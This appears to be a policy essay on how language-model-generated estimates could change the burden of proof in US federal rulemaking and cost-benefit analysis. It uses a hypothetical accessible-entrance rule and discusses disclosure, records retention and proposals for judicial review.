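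The Administrative Procedure Act imposes the stronger duty, requiring an agency to disclose the technical studies and data behind a rule. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, adds that an agency must fully defend any model it uses and take responsibility for the decision itself. He concludes that officials can't simply approve or proofread a language model's draft, and that checking one properly might take about as much work as writing the rule the ordinary way. Bull, by contrast, says officials process AI-generated material far faster than they could produce it themselves, but neither writer gives measurements.

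Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, called his legal arguments reasonable but "untested" in February 2026. In August, according to Bloomberg, former federal officials were still warning that courts might overturn rules made with AI. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation favours cutting rules, but its *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* also predicts swift legal challenges to the repeals and new legal questions about the tools.

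Judges may also struggle because nobody can see how an advanced model reached its result. Lauren McFerran, who directs a technology institute at the labour federation AFL-CIO, made this point on a panel sponsored by the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards, a left-leaning alliance, Government Executive reported. The problem seems less serious when a model finds a study and multiplies two numbers, because the agency can publish the study and the calculation, and a court can check both without understanding the model. If the model makes an educated guess about the value of access, there is no source to publish. The agency would then have to justify the figure another way or go back to describing the benefit in words.

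## How AI-generated analysis could shift the burden of proof

An agency that couldn't defend a model's guess about the value of access could go back to describing access in words. Agencies have relied on that fallback since 1981, but AI may make it harder to use. Nobody has shown this happening yet, so the argument rests on precedent. Mandatory cost-benefit analysis changed who had to explain what, and a tool that makes calculation nearly effortless might do the same. The argument can fail wherever the two situations differ, so each part of it needs a test that could show it to be wrong.

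### When "we could not quantify it" stops working

When an agency doesn't quantify an effect, it usually blames missing data, and the rule goes ahead anyway. That excuse became riskier after the SEC's court defeat in 2023, since an agency that ignores a method for estimating the effect suggested in a comment may now lose its rule. A language model can suggest a figure for any effect, so anyone who objects to a missing estimate can produce one within minutes and attach it to a comment.

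Suppose the agency proposes the entrance rule with an estimated net cost of $11 million a year. It explains that no study has put a dollar value on dignified access, and it judges that access is worth at least $5.50 a year to each of the 2 million people who would gain it, which is enough for the rule to break even. An association of building owners asks an AI model for a value and gets $2 per person. A disability group asks and gets $9. The lower guess adds $4 million to the benefits and leaves a net cost of $7 million. The higher guess adds $18 million and gives a net benefit of $7 million.

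Only the guess has changed in the analysis, so it determines whether the rule passes. The two guesses differ by a factor of 4.5, which isn't unusual. The newest models that Alexander and Kling tested valued cleaner water at about four to six times what households would pay.

The guesses also change who has to explain. Without them, the agency could point out that nobody had a figure and that $5.50 seemed modest. Once $2 is in the docket, the public file on the rule, $5.50 is almost three times the estimate on record, and the agency has to explain why $2 is too low. If the docket has $9 instead, the owners have to explain why that is too high. In either case, whoever rejects the number has to produce evidence, even though nobody had any evidence for it.

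Whether AI-generated estimates shift the burden of proof depends on whether OIRA and the courts require agencies to respond to them. An agency could reply that a guess without a source isn't a method. If judges agree, agencies will still be able to leave effects unquantified by saying they lack the data. The first court ruling on a commenter's AI-generated estimate will therefore be informative, as will the reasons agencies give for leaving effects unquantified. If agencies cite a lack of data much less often while the data stay as thin as before, AI-generated estimates are probably the cause.

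Regulation might improve if agencies could no longer use a lack of numbers as an excuse. Masur and Posner, quoted in The Regulatory Review, think missing numbers may be causing both too much and too little regulation, since agencies may be defending rules whose unquantified benefits are smaller than their known costs. Official figures could also benefit from a challenge. Rinehart took the chatbots' higher estimates of compliance hours as a sign that governments underestimate costs, and an agency would now have to answer him.

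A model can also estimate a rule's net benefits under many assumptions, which is tedious for a person. The table shows these estimates for the entrance rule, in millions of dollars a year.

| Value per death prevented | Access unpriced | Access at $2 | Access at $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.6 million (HHS, low) | −30.2 | −26.2 | −12.2 |
| $13 million (the example) | −11.0 | −7.0 | +7.0 |
| $21.5 million (HHS, high) | +14.5 | +18.5 | +32.5 |

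The guess about access changes the conclusion only in the middle row. Someone who accepts the low value of a life should oppose the rule under either guess, unless they think access is worth more than $15 a year. The whole table is far more useful than one total, but somebody has to ask for it, and neither the owners nor the disability group has much reason to.

### A price because the form has a space for it

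Justice Department officials chose to put prices on minutes saved in restrooms and on assaults in prison, and they had to find studies to support those prices. When an official asks a model to draft the analysis with all benefits in dollars, the model fills every row, so dignity may get a price without anyone deciding that it should have one.

A model's answer can depend on the form that officials give it. GPT-4o treated lives in different countries as equal once Khan and colleagues let it express no preference. A form that allowed "describe in words, no dollar value" would probably get that answer some of the time. Some proposals would remove that option. The Cicero Institute's *Cost Benefit Analysis Model Language* (2024), a draft bill for state legislatures, defines a cost as any loss of value resulting from a regulation and calls for converting that loss into money.

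Disability campaigners might welcome the $9 estimate because it gets the rule through, and Revesz and Livermore would tell them to use it. But the campaigners would then have argued that access is worth more than it costs. If a newer model estimates $2, they lose by the same argument, even though using the side door is no less humiliating than before. The claim that people shouldn't be sent to a side door at all doesn't depend on which model the agency uses, but it is awkward to return to that claim after arguing over the dollar value.

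Researchers could read comments and final rules over several years to see whether pricing has displaced the argument about exclusion. The signs would be that people who once wrote about exclusion now debate whether the figure should be $2 or $9, and that the agency's own description of the benefit has shrunk to a line. If agencies print a figure but still give exclusion as their reason for acting, pricing has not displaced the argument.

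The best reply is that language models, unlike spreadsheets and other earlier tools of quantification, work in words. A model could summarize 400 letters about the humiliation of having to use a side entrance and keep that summary next to the total in every briefing. It could also remind officials of the effects that have no price each time they revise the draft.

That would help, but quantification fixation, the tendency to favor whatever has a number, would still put the words at a disadvantage. Models also need prompting to look for such complaints. In DOCKET, GPT-5 mini produced arguments about what is right or fair far less often than human commenters did.

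### Choices that sit in a prompt

Agencies have long used a discount rate to decide how much the health of future generations should count, which turned a moral question into a technical setting. But OMB publishes its guidance on the rate, so opponents knew where to find the value choice.

Outsiders usually don't read the prompt. An official who types "list the main benefits over ten years" has set a time horizon and left out whatever the model ranks as minor. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, adds that over a long conversation a model's answers may start to rely on a user's premise as if it were established fact. If the official said at the start that the rule burdens owners, later answers may build on that remark, even if no one meant to slant the analysis.

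RealClearPolicy's *AI Tools for an Overburdened Regulatory System* (2026), which favours using AI to compare rules with statutes, accepts that someone must check the prompts for neutrality. Political bias gets most of the attention. At a panel covered by Government Executive, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen worried that officials might use Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company. A presidential order tells agencies to buy "ideologically neutral" AI. Neither concern covers omission, and a model that never mentions dignity could still pass a test for ideology.

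Omissions matter more when many agencies share a model. If ten agencies' economists each have an independent 1 in 5 chance of forgetting privacy, two of the ten analyses will omit it on average, and the chance that all ten do is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten agencies instead use one model, and there is a 1 in 5 chance that its defaults leave privacy out, the average is still two, but the chance that all ten analyses omit it is 1 in 5. In that case, no agency could notice the omission by reading another's analysis.

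Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) explain in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* that such gaps arise partly because what is missing from a model's training text is largely missing from its output. They want governments to choose their models deliberately instead of accepting a supplier's defaults, and to look outside the model for information on groups it represents badly.

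In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the law professor Nicholas Caputo (2026) calls the wider danger "values laundering", which is hiding a moral choice behind the apparent neutrality of an algorithm. He thinks the risk is worst where reasonable people disagree about values even when they agree on the science.

But Caputo also thinks AI can reveal such value choices. He imagines a tool for congressional staff that would analyze a rule's whole record, identify which value of life, discount rate and baseline the conclusion depends on, and show how the result changes under other assumptions. Agencies buried value choices in their analyses long before language models existed, and few outsiders had time to find them.

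Whether AI hides more than it reveals depends on whether agencies publish their prompts and how many different models they use. By Caputo's count, federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, 445 of them high-impact, but a list of tools doesn't include the prompts. Researchers could test for shared omissions now by giving the same ten proposed rules to three models and several human economists, then comparing the effects each one lists. If the models miss the same effects and the economists don't, the worry about shared omissions is justified. If the models differ from one another as much as the economists do, an agency could catch most omissions by running a second model.

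### Every old rule gets a score

Reagan and Obama both told agencies to re-examine existing rules, but agencies changed little. Once a rule had passed its cost-benefit test, it was fairly safe until somebody with power wanted to remove it. Fast AI analysis could end that protection. Virginia's tool takes at most 20 minutes for its fuller kind of analysis. At that rate, analyzing the roughly 200,000 federal regulations on DOGE's list would take about 67,000 hours, or less than three days with a thousand copies running at once.

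Even a fairly accurate tool would put many good rules under suspicion. Suppose a state scores 10,000 rules, of which 9,000 are worth keeping. The tool flags as bad 10 percent of the good rules and 80 percent of the bad ones. That makes 1,700 flagged rules, and 900 of them, more than half, are good. Each of the 900 needs someone to defend it, and the people who wrote it may have retired.

An agency that repeals a rule still has the formal burden of proof, because since *State Farm* it has had to give a court reasons for the repeal. The shift would happen earlier, inside the agency, where a low score from an AI analysis is already a reason to repeal a rule. DOGE's instructions to housing officials worked this way by making deletion the default.

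None of this matters unless a score has consequences, as it would under the Cicero Institute's bill. The bill requires a cost-benefit analysis whenever a rule comes up for renewal, bars rules whose projected costs exceed their projected benefits, and gives citizens a right to challenge a rule on the basis of the analysis. Under such a law, the entrance rule could fail at its first renewal.

The rule shouldn't fail, though, if the analysis is done properly. By then owners would have paid for most of the building work, and repeal wouldn't return that money, so an analyst should count only the costs still to come, which might be small. A model that copied the $50 million from the original analysis would overstate the remaining costs, and a reviewer with thousands of scores to check might not notice.

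Reviewing old rules can also show which ones to tighten, and the review need not be run by agencies that want to cut them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulatory Functions Most Amenable to AI-Driven Process Improvement* describes a 2013 proposal from the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, for an independent commission that would periodically evaluate rules submitted by the public. If a government's review scores thousands of rules and recommends strengthening almost none of them, the government is looking only for things to delete.

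### Cheap to write, expensive to check

Large, well-funded firms have always been able to fill an agency's docket with technical material, which makes taking part more expensive for everyone else. Wendy Wagner calls this information capture. Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that AI makes this strategy affordable for anyone.

He points out that the expense of a good comment used to be useful, because an official could infer that a person who had paid for one had something at stake and probably knew something. The comments were often worth reading. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 program offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive change in their final rules. If a polished comment costs nothing, an official can't infer anything from its polish.

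Broughel compares a flood of AI-generated comments with the economist George Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad offer a low price for all of them, and owners of good cars stop selling. In the same way, agencies may discount every comment, and people with real knowledge may stop sending them. Agencies were receiving fabricated comments in large numbers before chatbots. According to New York's attorney general, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, were fabricated.

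Volume matters even when the material is honest. Suppose an association spends an afternoon having a model write a comment that derives a cost estimate from 30 studies. An agency economist who needs two hours for each study will spend 60 hours checking it, and ten such comments will take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. The first comment filed sets the figure that everyone else argues about, and if one group files many comments, the last of its studies may go unchecked. *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a Tech Policy Press article by someone who studies judgment in highly automated work, finds that people get worse at spotting errors over time, especially when questioning the system seems more trouble than it is worth.

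Easily generated text also weakens the agency's side of the exchange. A contributor to Notice & Comment argues that the Administrative Procedure Act treats an agency's written replies as a proxy for having thought about the comments, and that this proxy fails if a model wrote them. Ascher quotes Bridget Dooling, an administrative law professor at Ohio State University, on the same risk: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

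All of this assumes that checking will still take a lot of work. Newer models should make it easy to confirm that a study exists and that the arithmetic is right. That would remove much of the problem for cost estimates, but not for a figure like $9, which isn't based on a study.

The tools behind the flood also let a disability organization that could never have paid an economist file its own analysis. Caputo expects rich parties to buy better systems, but he thinks ordinary people might still gain more, because the rich start so far ahead. Broughel predicts otherwise, and researchers could use dockets to test the two predictions by recording which groups file estimates and how often the agency answers them or changes the rule. Caputo is right if small groups get answers about as often as trade associations do, and Broughel is right if agencies start to answer all technical comments with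 the same paragraph.

Ascher suggests that agencies themselves shouldn't use a model's output where checking it would take as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can easily check an AI-generated conclusion that a rule is consistent with one judgment, but not a conclusion that it is consistent with every relevant precedent.

For the entrance rule, this limit would let the agency use a model's estimate of building costs, because an economist can trace it to price lists. It would exclude the $9 guess about access, because the only way to check it is to survey disabled people about what access is worth to them, and an agency with that survey wouldn't need the guess. Ascher is unsure about summaries of comments, because checking them thoroughly means reading the comments. He suggests trying models on past rulemakings that staff have already summarized.

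His other principles come from thinking of a model as a junior employee. Staff should ask for the strongest counterarguments before asking for a conclusion, review each answer alongside its prompts, and generate no more text than they have time to check.

Ascher also suggests asking the same question several times, since differences between the answers reveal uncertainty. This helps expose weak answers, but agreement proves less than he implies. One of the older models in Alexander and Kling's test accepted an absurdly high water tax every time. Ascher admits that no prompt will stop officials under pressure from steering a model to the answer they want.

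### Better decisions or better-looking reasons

Broughel wrote his article in reply to an essay in which Caputo argued that AI could improve how bureaucracies perceive, reason and remember. The fuller version of Caputo's argument starts from the fact that governments need experts to deal with complex problems, but expertise makes their decisions hard for anyone else to follow. Courts respond by checking whether the agency followed the right steps, and agencies then write longer documents, which become impossible to follow too. EPA's 2024 revision of the fine-particle standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation to change one number.

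Caputo thinks AI can make such a decision easier to understand. An agency could publish an assistant that explains a proposed rule to a shopkeeper or a wheelchair user, answers questions about their situation and cites the documents it relies on. The assistant could then help them write an objection that the agency has to answer. Caputo knows that an agency could bias the assistant towards its own proposal, so he wants a law requiring the assistant to present credible alternatives and the best arguments for them.

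Broughel replies that this treats government as if it lacked only information, when officials also have aims that the technology doesn't change. He doubts that the reasoning an agency presents is how it reached its decision. If he is right, a better drafting tool would produce better-looking justifications for decisions already made, and make government busier but no more effective.

In a note published with the article, Caputo concedes that agencies need reasons to use AI well, and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he argues that Broughel has considered only the government's use of AI. Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agency decisions directly, and that scrutiny might give agencies the incentive they lack.

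Broughel's view has a good deal of historical support, since agencies have often written the cost-benefit analysis after making the decision. But a justification can matter even if it isn't the true motive. The SEC lost its rule on share buybacks because of gaps in its published analysis. If overseers get better at finding such gaps, agencies will have to worry about them whatever their motives.

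Caputo's hope needs overseers who want to look, and he admits that legislators often don't. It also needs something to look at.

### An AI use that nobody can see

When someone challenges a rule, judges ordinarily accept what the agency tells them about its procedure, the record it relied on and its reasons, unless the challenger gives them grounds for doubt. Lawyers call this the presumption of regularity. *When Government Gets It Right* (Kranz, 2025) describes it as the assumption that the government follows the rules and tells the truth.

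Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) reproduces the summary of a forthcoming article in which Dooling applies this to AI. To argue that an agency misused AI in writing a rule, a challenger has to know that the agency used AI on that rule. Agencies don't disclose this for individual rules, and the rule's text may not reveal it, so the challenger has the burden of proving something only the agency can see.

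Dooling observes that the public never knew which staff members wrote a regulation, or whether an outside interest supplied some of the wording. That secrecy might have been acceptable while people could assume the agency controlled the writing. The use of contractors had already weakened that assumption, and she thinks AI destroys it.

Agencies could face demanding legal requirements if their use of AI were visible. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis propose extending agencies' existing duty to defend their mathematical models, so that an agency would have to explain how it chose a language model, prompted it and checked its answers.

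Ascher and Lewis also see possible legal claims about how the agency treated objections. Officials are not allowed to have an unalterably closed mind, but this is so hard to prove that, as far as they know, no challenger has ever done it. A challenger might succeed if the agency used a model instructed to rebut every comment.

None of these duties helps a challenger who doesn't know the agency used a model, which gives the agency a reason not to disclose it. An agency that discloses a model may face demands for the prompts, the tests and its reasons for trusting the model, while one that says nothing gets the benefit of the presumption.

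The prompts may not last long either. In August 2026, the National Archives advised agencies on which AI materials they have to keep, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Under its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, prompts and answers that an agency saves and relies on in a decision are likely to be federal records, while queries an official keeps for personal convenience probably aren't. A record that serves only to create a later one can be destroyed as soon as the later one exists, so an agency might be able to delete the exchange that produced the $9 once the figure was in the draft analysis. Each agency decides how the categories apply.

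Challengers can attack a number without addressing who or what produced it. If the agency's table values access at $9 and cites no study, a court can find that inadequate whether a model, a contractor or an economist invented the figure. Omissions are harder to challenge this way because a reader can't question a benefit that isn't in the document, although a commenter who thinks of it can raise it before the rule is final.

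Kranz reports that courts have recently begun to question the government's explanations more often. The burden that Dooling describes will move back to the agency if judges start to ask whether a model produced an estimate, but not if they keep refusing to look behind the published record.

### Where the precedent fits badly

An AI-generated estimate does not shift the burden of proof if nobody has to read or answer it. Reagan's order required the agencies it covered to do cost-benefit analysis, and OIRA could hold up a rule until they had done it. No federal order requires an agency to estimate anything with a language model. OMB has told agencies to adopt AI faster, but officials can still commission a survey instead.

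In practice the choice may be narrower. For example, the Transportation Department's 30-day target for draft rules leaves little time for a survey. States could also make the duty binding. A law like the Cicero Institute's bill would reproduce much of the 1981 arrangement, with citizens in place of OIRA.

The second, more damaging weakness is that the federal government is now relaxing the duty to quantify, at least for benefits. In January 2026, after news that EPA would stop pricing the health gains from cleaner air, the law firm Foley Hoag objected in a commentary titled *There's No Such Thing As "Cost" Analysis Or "Benefit" Analysis* (2026). If uncertainty can excuse an agency from using such well-researched figures, a chatbot's $9 figure will not force anyone to act.

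Quick estimates can end the excuse for leaving out benefits only if somebody with power insists on them, such as a court, a state legislature or a later administration. Until then, federal agencies have more use for quick estimates of costs than of benefits, because the 2025 regulatory budget counts only costs. Outsiders will probably make more use of the benefit estimates, as the Institute for Policy Integrity already does with its tally of what agencies leave out.

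It is also unclear which way the burden would move. Critics long expected cost-benefit analysis to hold back environmental and safety rules, but Cecot, writing in The Regulatory Review, thinks experience has increasingly shown otherwise, and that courts helped by demanding reasoned explanations. Researchers have found only faint effects of the mandate on what agencies decide. The precedent is a reason to expect that AI will change who has to explain a missing or unwelcome number, but it is a much poorer guide to whether there will be more rules or fewer.

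### Practices that would put the burden elsewhere

An agency could attach a note to every estimate giving its source and, if a model produced it, the prompt, the model's name and version, and the spread of answers over repeated runs. Fourie and colleagues would scale the disclosure to the model's role, requiring much more for supplying a benefit figure than for fixing grammar. With the note in the record, the owners could see that the $9 came from one question to one model, and the agency would have to defend the figure. If the agency is honest, the notes would also reveal the invisible use that Dooling describes.

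Agencies won't volunteer to open their AI systems to scrutiny if doing so only helps challengers, so Caputo proposes a legal presumption in return. If an agency documented each AI system it relied on, including its data, tests, known failures and changes, and had independent auditors check the system, courts would presume that the technical parts of the agency's decision were reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw.

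This is a sensible exchange for a model that sorts benefit claims, because auditors can count its errors. It is risky for the entrance rule, because auditors have no correct value of access to compare with the $9, yet a well-documented system would still get the presumption. The burden of proof would then fall on whichever side the guess had hurt, the wheelchair users or the owners. Courts could avoid this by limiting the presumption to outputs that an auditor can score.

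A required list of unpriced effects would do more to protect values that nobody can score. The agency would have to name each effect without a dollar value, state who gains or loses and how many they are, and explain how the effect influenced the decision. It could include a model's estimate in the total only if staff could check the evidence behind it, though it could show a break-even figure beside the total. Officials would have to justify dropping an effect from the list, whereas now an effect can disappear because nobody mentioned it. A model would be good at drafting this list, as long as the people affected could add to it.

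Rival analyses would show which assumptions decide a rule. If the owners and the disability group each filed one in a common format, a reader could see that they disagreed only about whether to use $2 or $9. Public money could pay for analyses by groups that can't afford their own. To keep the volume down, an agency could apply Ascher's limit to outsiders and set aside any estimate that would take longer to verify than to redo. Filers would then have to supply sources and calculations that others can check. Judges would need to accept setting an estimate aside on these grounds as a proper answer to a comment, and after the SEC's defeat it isn't certain that they would.

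These practices depend on the comment period, and agencies now have permission to repeal some rules without one. In those cases, the public would see the prompts and lists of unpriced effects only when the repeal was issued, and the people harmed by it would still have to sue to challenge it.
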